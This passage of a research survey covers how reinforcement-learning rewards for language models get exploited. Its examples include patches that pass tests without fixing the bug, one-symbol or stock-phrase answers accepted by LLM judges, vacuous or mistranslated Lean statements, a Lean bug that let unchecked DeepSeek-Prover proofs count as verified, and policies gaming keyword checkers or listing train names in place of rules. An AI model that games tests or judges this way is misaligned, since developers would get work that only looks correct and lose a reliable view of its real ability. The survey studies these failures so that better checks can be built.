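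*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* applies the same idea to MBPP, another collection of basic Python tasks. MBPP has about three tests per task, and an extended version called MBPP+ has about 105. Before any training, a code model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each task. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the extra ones. All of these failures came from about a third of the tasks.

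Some of those programs were correct, because a few of the extra tests reject valid solutions or use inputs that the task rules out. Excluding the known faults lowers the rate to 13.71%, which is probably still too high. A closer inspection of programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones during later training runs found real bugs in only 47.57% of them. If the same proportion held before training, about 7% of the passing programs would be wrong.

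Wrong solutions can pass tests more easily on larger programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, which succeeds if it passes the project's tests. In 2025, the UTBoost audit added tests that rejected some previously accepted patches, and the PatchDiff audit showed that passing patches often behave differently from the developers' own fix.

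In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) deliberately searched for wrong patches. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and the beginning of the reference patch, and told it to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran its patches on 49 tasks and compared each passing patch with the reference, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. At least one patch passed on 14 tasks, but on three of these, every passing patch was the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it. The other 11 tasks (22.4%) had a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference. Without the comparison, the rate would have been 28.6%, close to the 28.5% that Gupta and Joshi took from an earlier version of the paper.

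The result depends heavily on the attacker. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, such a patch passed on an average of 57.8% of the tasks. Because different behaviour isn't always wrong, Rajan also made a stricter count of only the tasks where the difference appeared on an input that the issue describes. This gave 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one. The 49 tasks all came from the first 50 in the data set and covered only two projects, so the rates may not hold for the whole benchmark.

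A task can be vulnerable even if an ordinary policy would never write the patch that an attacker finds. For training, it is more useful to know how many ordinary passing patches are wrong. Rajan estimated this from patches that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding agent. Among 873 patches that differed from the reference text, 19.4% also behaved differently on an input from the issue. A language model reviewed these cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. The estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on whether a second reviewer had to agree, and no person checked the labels.

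Some of the accepted mistakes are easy to see in the code. For example, one of the attacker's patches applied encryption settings only for the exact file names in the test. The tests can't distinguish this from a general fix, but a reward model that reads the patch might. The reward model would have much more difficulty detecting a subtle logical error in an honest attempt.

Tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The sample contained only hard tasks, so the figure isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, but it shows that on many hard tasks a failed test is weak evidence of a bad patch.

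Attempts to fix weak tests often make them too strict. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches, the reference patch failed 61.9% of them. Running each new test on the reference patch first identifies these faulty tests, provided the patch is correct. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's one-shot attacks still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

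### Judges and reward models

A language-model judge reads answers more flexibly than a matcher, but it also accepts more wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which the matcher accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. The judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Youden's index is therefore about 0.90 for the matcher and 0.50 for the judge. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which most of the answers that automatic graders disagreed about were wrong, which suggests that the disagreements usually arose because a grader accepted a wrong answer.

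Some judges accept answers with no content. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers replaced the answer with a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock phrase that normally introduces a solution. Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. These models date from 2024, so current judges may do better, but a policy could still exploit a judge that accepts such answers as often as o1 did.

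Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 mathematics problems. The table shows acceptance rates for three of these kinds: an opening phrase that asserts the answer is correct, an imitation of an explanation, and an empty symbol such as an opening brace.

| Judge | Opening phrase | Fake explanation | Empty symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.8% | 77.9% | 44.4% |
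| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 21.7% | 25.5% | 23.6% |
| The same model after training as a judge | 35.0% | 27.6% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The second and third rows show that accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee resistance to fake ones. Training the model as a judge improved its performance on real answers but made it more likely to accept all three kinds of fake. xVerify-3B, though small, rarely accepted a fake. It gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less text for a fake answer to influence. Qwen2.5-72B resisted these fakes but did badly with similar ones in the study above, so the rate at which a judge accepts one set of fakes under one prompt can't be assumed to hold for another.

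Judges also make mistakes about programs. Rajan asked a judge whether each newly written test would block a particular wrong patch, then ran the tests to check. The runs settled 61 of the judge's "yes" verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. Adding more judges may not help much, because they tend to fail on the same answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

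Not all reward models lean towards accepting answers. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested three reward models on sets of answers, half correct and half altered copies. To make the altered copies, the researchers changed numbers in solutions from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and inserted bugs into programs from APPS (programming problems). A score above zero counted as acceptance.

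| Reward model | Task | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS | 53% | 23.3% |

The first row repeats the rates quoted earlier for AceMath-7B-RM. The same model accepted 46.4% of the wrong answers to Tao and colleagues' hard problems, far more than the 2.0% here. Their cut-off was stricter (a score of at least 1), so it can't explain the difference. The type of wrong answer is a likelier cause. A changed number often contradicts the steps around it, whereas a model's own wrong solution can be consistent throughout. A policy in training produces its own wrong solutions, so the 2.0% is probably too optimistic. The 39.2% may be too pessimistic if, as seems likely, the correct answers were the data set's own brief solutions rather than the longer ones that models write.

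Each altered copy looks almost the same as its original, so the copies also give a rough test of whether a score follows correctness or presentation. A reward model that responded only to presentation would accept originals and copies at about the same rate. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 60.8% of the originals and 2.0% of the copies, so its score clearly reflects correctness. RM-Mistral-7B, a general preference model from 2024, accepted 76.7% of the original programs and 53% of those with bugs. Its score reflects correctness a little, but far too little to overrule a reasonable test suite.

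The reverse test keeps an answer's content and changes its wording. Gupta and Joshi cite one such test of a process reward model, run after researchers had trained a policy to raise the model's scores. Rephrasing the policy's answers removed 43% of the gain in score, which means much of what the policy had learned was a writing style. Neither test measures how often current preference models rank a polished wrong answer above a plain correct one. The error rates in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis don't either, because it largely excluded preference models.

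### How far the rates hold for new answers

Almost all of these rates describe answers from models that weren't being trained against the signal being audited. Gupta and Joshi cite one study that tested a verifier, working without a reference answer, on answers from different models. Its false-acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models got stronger, presumably because their mistakes became more convincing. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. Because the study compared separate models rather than following one through training, its results only suggest how the rates might drift during training. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how far static audits understate the false acceptances a policy can exploit.

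An audit on ordinary answers can also rank signals in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues trained a judge that was more accurate than the model they started from, yet their policy learned to exploit the trained judge and not the original. The original accepted many of the fake answers too, so the fake-answer test didn't predict the outcome either. Huang and colleagues suggest their policy was too weak to find the original's flaws, in which case a stronger policy might have exploited both.

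Some audits predict part of what happens in training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the tasks whose tests accepted the most wrong programs before training were largely the ones that rewarded wrong programs during it, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a task in which a program can check a model's reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. Its audit measures whether a flawed reward scores answers too high or too low, and how often it prefers the worse of two answers. Together, these measurements predicted which of four kinds of outcome a training run would have. The second measurement may be especially useful for learned scores, because GRPO also compares answers. But the audit relied on an exact check of the reasoning, which developers rarely have for the tasks where the two signals disagree.

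## Proof checkers and valid proofs of the wrong statement

The proof checker Lean gets its strong guarantee from a small core program called the kernel. People and models usually write Lean proofs with tactics, small programs that fill in steps. Lean expands the result into elementary steps, and the kernel checks each one, so it will reject a faulty step whether the error came from a bug in a tactic or from the model's bad reasoning.

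*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces the steps from the original problem to the reported score, and the kernel covers only one of them.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Does the kernel detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in ordinary language | The claim is false or ambiguous | No |
| Formal statement | The translation drops a condition or changes the meaning | No |
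| Proof | A step doesn't follow | Yes |
| Software around the kernel | The proof never reaches the kernel, or relies on extra axioms | No |
| Reported score | The score counts a proof that nobody checked properly | No |

### A theorem that is true for the wrong reason

FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean statements, includes a problem about a sequence in which, for every positive integer *n*, the terms $a_d$ add up to $2^n$ when *d* runs over the divisors of *n*. The sequence starts 2, 2, 6, and the task is to prove that *n* always divides $a_n$. The Lean version reads:

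```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
  (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
  ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) include 0, so the assumption `ha` also covers *n* = 0. Lean treats 0 as having no divisors in this sum, so the sum is 0, but $2^0$ is 1. The assumption therefore implies that 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the case *n* = 0 is enough to prove the statement, and the same argument would also prove that *n* never divides $a_n$.

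The repair has to restrict both the assumption and the conclusion to positive *n*. Restricting only the assumption makes the theorem false, because the conclusion still covers 0. Zero divides only itself, and nothing in the problem determines $a_0$.

Mistranslation can also turn a true claim into a false one. Another FormalMath problem is to show that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive integers. This is true, since b = a + 2 works. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so b = 1, 2 and 3 all give 5 instead of 2, 1 and 2. As a result, 2, which is 1² + 1, no longer has the second form. No proof can pass, so a policy gets no reward on this problem however good its reasoning is.

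### What audits of formal statements found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for such traps and ran them on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, 10,318 statements in all. If a statement divides by a variable, for example, the programs try to prove that the variable isn't 0 and report a finding if they can't. They reported 4,833 findings, but some are false alarms, one statement can trigger several, and many of the versions overlap, so this isn't a count of wrong statements.

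A more reliable count is the 398 findings that a machine can confirm, for instance with a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions. Half of these, 199, came from DeepSeek's ProverBench benchmark and concerned axioms or unproved placeholders, which a prover can cite instead of proving anything.

Faulty statements can make a prover's score too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals; one solved three of the corrected versions, and the other solved two. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate textbook problems, repairing statements that were too weak lowered pass rates.

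Automatic checks have trouble catching statements that are easier than the original problem, because these may still be true and free of contradictions. A 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but a widely used Lean version leaves out the second part. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports that an inspection of Lean 4 versions of ProofNet found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries. The automatic audit could confirm only five faults in a version of the same benchmark.

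A weak statement can also make an open problem look solved. Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, produced a valid proof of a formal version of Problem 124, one of the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than what Erdős had meant. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the error went unnoticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. They also mention missing assumptions in Problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in Problem 480. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026).

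### Proofs that never reached the kernel

The software around the kernel caused a different failure in 2025. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained a prover with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if Lean verified the proof and 0 otherwise. They then trained a smaller model the same way. On PutnamBench, a set of 658 university competition problems, the small model solved 13 that the large one hadn't, which raised the combined total from 49 to 62. Ren and colleagues noticed that many of the small model's proofs used an unusual group of commands for the sizes of sets. They presented this as a skill discovered by reinforcement learning.

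Members of the Lean community soon found another explanation, which Rute (2025) summarized in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*. Many of the suspicious proofs called `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a way to finish a step. When the search fails, the command leaves a placeholder, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. But Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, had a bug in its front end, the part that prepares a proof for the kernel. If a proof with a placeholder also contained a certain kind of type mismatch, which the commands for set sizes could cause, the front end dropped the theorem without a warning. The kernel never checked the proof, and DeepSeek's software treated the absence of an error message as success.

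One of the affected problems takes an *n* × *n* table of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal, and asks for a proof that any block of *a* rows and *b* columns containing only 1s has *ab* ≤ *n*. The model's proof notes that *a* and *b* are each at most *n*, then calls `apply?` for the claim itself. It never uses the orthogonality of the rows, but the claim is false without it, since a 2 × 2 table of 1s has *n* = 2 and *ab* = 4. A careful reader or a good judge could have noticed the gap. But reading alone doesn't guarantee that either, since Ren and colleagues had looked at these proofs and printed this one as an example.

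Rute counted at least three bad proofs, two on PutnamBench and one on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at Epoch AI, also raised the problem publicly. The damage on miniF2F was probably small. *ProofGate* audited 635 released miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek's prover and one other, and found no placeholders.

Lean's developers fixed the bug in a newer version. Rute also recommended having Lean list the axioms that each finished theorem depends on. In this case, Lean would have reported that the theorem didn't exist. The strictest test is usually a separate tool that runs stored proofs through the kernel again, but on its own it would have missed the problem because Lean had stored nothing.

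A later flaw affected native evaluation, a fast mode in which Lean runs compiled code instead of having the kernel check every step. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed that native and ordinary evaluation could give different results for the same expression. Its paper *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses this discrepancy to derive a contradiction, and then derives the theorem from the contradiction. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and a second within five days. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise benchmark developers to forbid or restrict native evaluation because it makes a proof depend on the whole compiler.

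### Judges that compare the statement with the problem

Lean can detect some bad statements. If it accepts a proof of a statement's negation, the statement is false, and if it accepts a proof that the assumptions contradict each other, the statement is vacuously true. Even when a statement has neither flaw, somebody has to read it alongside the intended problem to find out whether it expresses that problem.

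Language models can help check whether a formal statement matches the original problem, though early results were poor. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave models 92 problems with known errors or corrections and asked about six kinds of mismatch in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so a developer who discarded every statement it flagged would lose about three sound ones for each faulty one. The model was better at detecting missing conditions than changes in meaning introduced by translation.

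Newer models have helped find translation mistakes in harder material. For the *Annals* dataset, researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra look for mistranslations, and checked the models' findings themselves. The models had found mistakes in 11 of the 50 reviewed statements. For another seven, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers fixed every problem before release.

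A prover that sees the original problem can also notice when the formal statement doesn't match it. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* describes a system that had both the English and Lean versions of PutnamBench problems and corrected errors in 15 statements while proving them. In training, such corrections would need an independent check, because a policy that can rewrite its own task could earn reward by making the theorem easier.

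The risk is greater if a model translates every answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that turns ordinary mathematical answers into Lean statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. If the kernel checked the proofs properly, most of those errors must have come from the translation or the surrounding software.

### Grading proofs in ordinary language

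Another way to avoid mistranslation is to leave the proof in ordinary language and train a model to grade it. Unlike an answer matcher, this model grades the reasoning, and it can grade proofs of theorems that have no final number to match.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes such a system. A grading model, which the paper calls a verifier, reads a proof and looks for faults. Because a grader can invent faults, the researchers added a check on whether the reported faults are real. They then trained a proof-writing model to earn high grades and rewarded it for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. As the proofs became harder to grade, the researchers spent more computation on grading and trained the grader on the resulting labels, with no human annotation at that stage. The finished model did well on competition mathematics.

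If the developer wants sound reasoning, a low grade should count even when an answer matcher accepts the final number. But the grade is still a learned score that a policy can exploit, and labels based on the grader's own verdicts can preserve its consistent mistakes. The second check reduces invented faults, but it can't catch faults the grader misses because it examines only those the grader reports.

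### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, found by a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree *d* whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. Under the conjecture, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the polynomial's variance, however many bits there are. This implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer.

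If the formal statement omitted the words "however many bits there are", the bound could shrink as the number of bits *n* grows, and the theorem would be easy to prove. The influences of all the bits add up to at least *v*, so one of them must be at least *v*/*n*. The kernel would also accept a proof of this version, but we would learn nothing new about quantum computers from it.

Lean accepted the first complete proof on the third day of the run and an improved version later, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that Jim Halverson checked the proof and the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined its Lean version. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August knew the conjecture well enough to recognise a weaker statement put in its place. They also read the proof, sent comments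 and wrote an exposition for other experts.

Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when it was announced. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) said he believed it anyway because of the Lean certificate and because experts had gone through the argument and understood it.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimization problems, appeared in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a Lean certificate, but that apparently almost nobody had understood it yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper close to unreadable without AI help. A preference model could reasonably give such a paper a low score, but the score would not be evidence against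 the theorem.

### Which disagreements the kernel can settle

When a judge flags a step in a proof that Lean has accepted, the developer can run the proof again on a current version, list its axioms and turn off native evaluation. If the proof still passes, the kernel's result should override the judge's, however strange the proof looks. The kernel's result should also override the judge's when the kernel rejects a formal proof that the judge rates highly, because that proof is wrong or incomplete as written. The idea behind the proof may still be sound, but if every attempt to prove the statement fails, the statement may be false.

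The kernel accepts valid proofs of faithful and empty statements alike, so it can't determine whether the theorem is the right one. A person or judge who has compared the statement with the problem should decide that. A very short proof of a famously hard problem is a good reason to repeat the comparison.

A fault in the formal statement affects every attempt at that problem. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, GRPO rewards whichever attempts exploit the contradiction. Developers can therefore check each statement once, before training, instead of adding a judge's score to the reward for every proof. Training then doesn't push the policy to write proofs that fool the judge.

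## Training runs that exploited one of the signals

Researchers test whether training exploits a signal by using that signal as the reward and tracking a better, unrewarded measure of the intended goal. If the reward keeps rising while the better measure stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the signal's errors. Researchers have run such experiments on both learned scores and checkers.

### Reward models pushed too far

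In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because enough human judgments would have cost too much. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized a policy against each smaller model. They also scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

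The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. The gold score followed a regular curve in *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. They fitted one curve for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the highest-scoring one is the output:

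$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

*R* is the change in gold score, and α and β have different values for each curve. Under best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. A policy five times as large gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

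Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the learned score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise were both normally distributed, answers with higher learned scores would always have higher gold scores on average. The errors must therefore be more harmful than that, for example by growing as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on.

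*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proposed a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments. Both studies show that a learned score can diverge from the preferences behind its training labels, but they don't measure correctness, because their gold standard is another reward model.

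### Judges won over by empty and convincing answers

On mathematics problems, an answer key can be the better measure. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of the policy's answers to a language-model judge became the same stock opening phrase. In another study, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the policies settled on within about 170 steps. When Huang and colleagues used their specially trained judge as the reward, its verdicts diverged from true accuracy near step 450. Policies have also exploited process reward models used as the reward.

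*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied a failure that is much harder to notice than empty answers. A 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school word problems, judged its own answers without a reference, and then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The required answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. During training, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its accuracy against a hidden answer key went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

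As a control, Zhou used the answer key to choose the preferred answers and kept everything else the same. The gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth then barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The judge's reward therefore caused the inflation.

The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted and its Youden's index, before and after training.

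| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

A developer who monitors for exploitation with a second judge that isn't part of the reward may get little warning. Unanimous approval from three different judges was also unreliable, because the judges shared many weaknesses.

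The most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before it used the policy's, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Telling the judge to recompute the answer without committing to one first hadn't worked. The remedy makes the judge something like an answer matcher that writes its own reference, so it depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, as this one usually could.

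Acceptance can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so the possible gap also depends on the policy. When the policy could reason at length, it got 83.6% of problems right before training, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points.

### What "good enough" covers

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026) seems to point the other way. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a judge decided which ones the answer met. They screened 52 judges and picked 12 for training. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) served as references and graded the trained policies.

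Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, scored 1 point lower on average than those trained with the best judge in each comparison, and achieved 95% of the possible improvement. Grading 1,000 medical answers cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. But Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer couldn't have been sure of picking it in advance. An even cheaper option fell 6.2 points short on one set of medical questions.

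Agreement with the references poorly predicted which judge would train the best policy. GPT oss 20B agreed with the references more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37 on the medical questions, while the policy trained with Grok scored 0.46.

The errors in this study are disagreements between cheap judges and frontier judges about whether an answer meets a criterion. Plesner and colleagues planted no exploits and had no ground truth. Two experts reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no mistakes, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small. If training produced answers that the cheap judge and all three reference judges wrongly accepted, as Zhou's results suggest it could, the study would count them as improvements.

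Some of its judges made the policies they trained worse. LFM2 24B, which agreed least with the references among the judges discussed, left the smallest policy well below its starting point. An 8-billion-parameter model also ended below its starting point when the judge was the same 8-billion-parameter model, even though that judge agreed with the references about as often as Gemma 4 26B did. The finding is best read as advice about price, since an expensive judge may not train a better policy than a cheap one that has passed screening.

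In other rubric experiments, exploitation grew during training. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which a weak medical judge credited the policy with meeting more and more criteria, and the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Better grading couldn't have fixed this problem because the rubric itself was at fault.

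### Checkers with a planted flaw

Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in an otherwise perfect checker to see how an exploitable checker affects a policy. The policies had to add and subtract several decimal numbers, and the altered checker accepted certain wrong answers as well as correct ones. The table shows accuracy on new problems after 500 training steps.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
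|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of them, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any that contain "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any that contain "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Randomly accepting half the wrong answers did far less damage than rewarding either keyword. The two keywords had very different effects because they led policies to answer in different ways. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of an ordinary solution. They soon earned full reward on almost every answer, so they stopped improving, but they could still do arithmetic. Policies rewarded for "python" began to write Python-like code and made up its output because they couldn't run it.

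Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

Here *S_t* is the set of answers that contain the phrase *t*, and *A\** is the advantage each would get from a perfect checker. If C is positive, answers with the phrase tend to be better than the rest of their group. They repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, training one model for each. Four of them show the pattern:

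| Accepted phrase | Share of answers at first | C | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase that correlated with wrong answers destroyed the policy, while a rarer one with almost the same C disappeared during training and did no harm. Phrases that correlated with correct answers spread whether or not they were common, and accuracy stalled.

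The flaw also has to work reliably. When "python" earned the reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not use the keyword and learned almost normally, probably because an answer with made-up output then earns 0.5 on average, which is below the group's average once more than half of the other answers are correct.

Using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to prevent most of the stalling. Preventing the collapse required using one on every second step, and in most cases the policy kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct reasoning.

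### Checkers with flaws of their own

Ordinary checkers have unintended flaws. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) used puzzles that describe a set of trains and say which ones go east. The task is to find a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the answer puts each listed train in the right group, so a policy can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

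Helff and colleagues detect answers that list train names instead of giving a rule by renaming all the trains and cars and testing the same answer again. A real rule still works, but a list of the old names fails. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary test and one with the renamed trains. In the first copy, the reward and the score on renamed trains rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score on renamed trains levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The second copy showed almost no gap. On hard puzzles, released models trained with checkers, including some from the GPT-5 family, also listed names instead of giving a rule.

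A judge that read the answers could reject a plain list of names, but some models disguised the list as a rule. Renaming catches both plain and disguised lists, so in this case a better checker is a safer fix than a judge.

*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with programs for graphics processors. The task is to write a fast custom program in the Triton language, but a model can pass the unit tests by handing the main computation to an existing library. Two earlier specialist models did this more often than the general models they came from. One had learned only from examples, without reinforcement learning, so exploitation of the tests can't explain the whole increase. Woo and colleagues added program checks and a judge that looks for such delegation, and their model produced far fewer invalid programs.

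The preregistered experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* had a milder result. One set of policies was trained on MBPP's original tests and another on a much larger set of extra tests, with the same 250 tasks and five runs each. After 400 steps, the original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the extra tests. On held-out tasks scored with the extra tests, the policies trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points behind the others, and the gap was very probably below 0.75 points. Both sets had improved on their starting model.

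Some wrong programs earned reward, but training didn't make the policy write more of them. About 15% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests both early and late in training. The mistakes were mostly ones the untrained models already made. GRPO gave them little advantage over correct programs, because two programs in the same group that both pass get the same reward. Among groups with at least one passing program, only about 12% had passing programs that all failed the extra tests.

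The share also didn't grow in two other small models trained for 800 steps, although the experiment could easily have missed a four-point rise in one of them. All the models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find weaknesses in the tests that these could not.

The study also tested whether strong judges could recognise the wrong programs by reading them. Shown one correct and one wrong program that had both passed the tests, GPT-5.6 ranked the correct one higher about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. But when the programs were written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro or another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, both judges did so only 59% to 64% of the time, regardless of which model had written the code. This suggests that a learned score is much more useful for catching wrong programs that a weak test suite passes when the judge is far stronger than the policy.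 The comparison was exploratory and covered only one benchmark.

### A task with an exact measure of the reasons

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026) trains a model to explain decisions made under access rules, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. The model has to name the features that led to the decision. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features matter. The true reward is high when the explanation names those features and few others.

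The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each of several flawed rewards, while the exact program scored every answer. The true score started at 0.731. Where there are two final scores, they come from separate runs.

| Reward used in training | Prefers the worse answer | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 50% | 0.714 |
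| Checks that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks that no important feature is missing | 13% | 0.692 |
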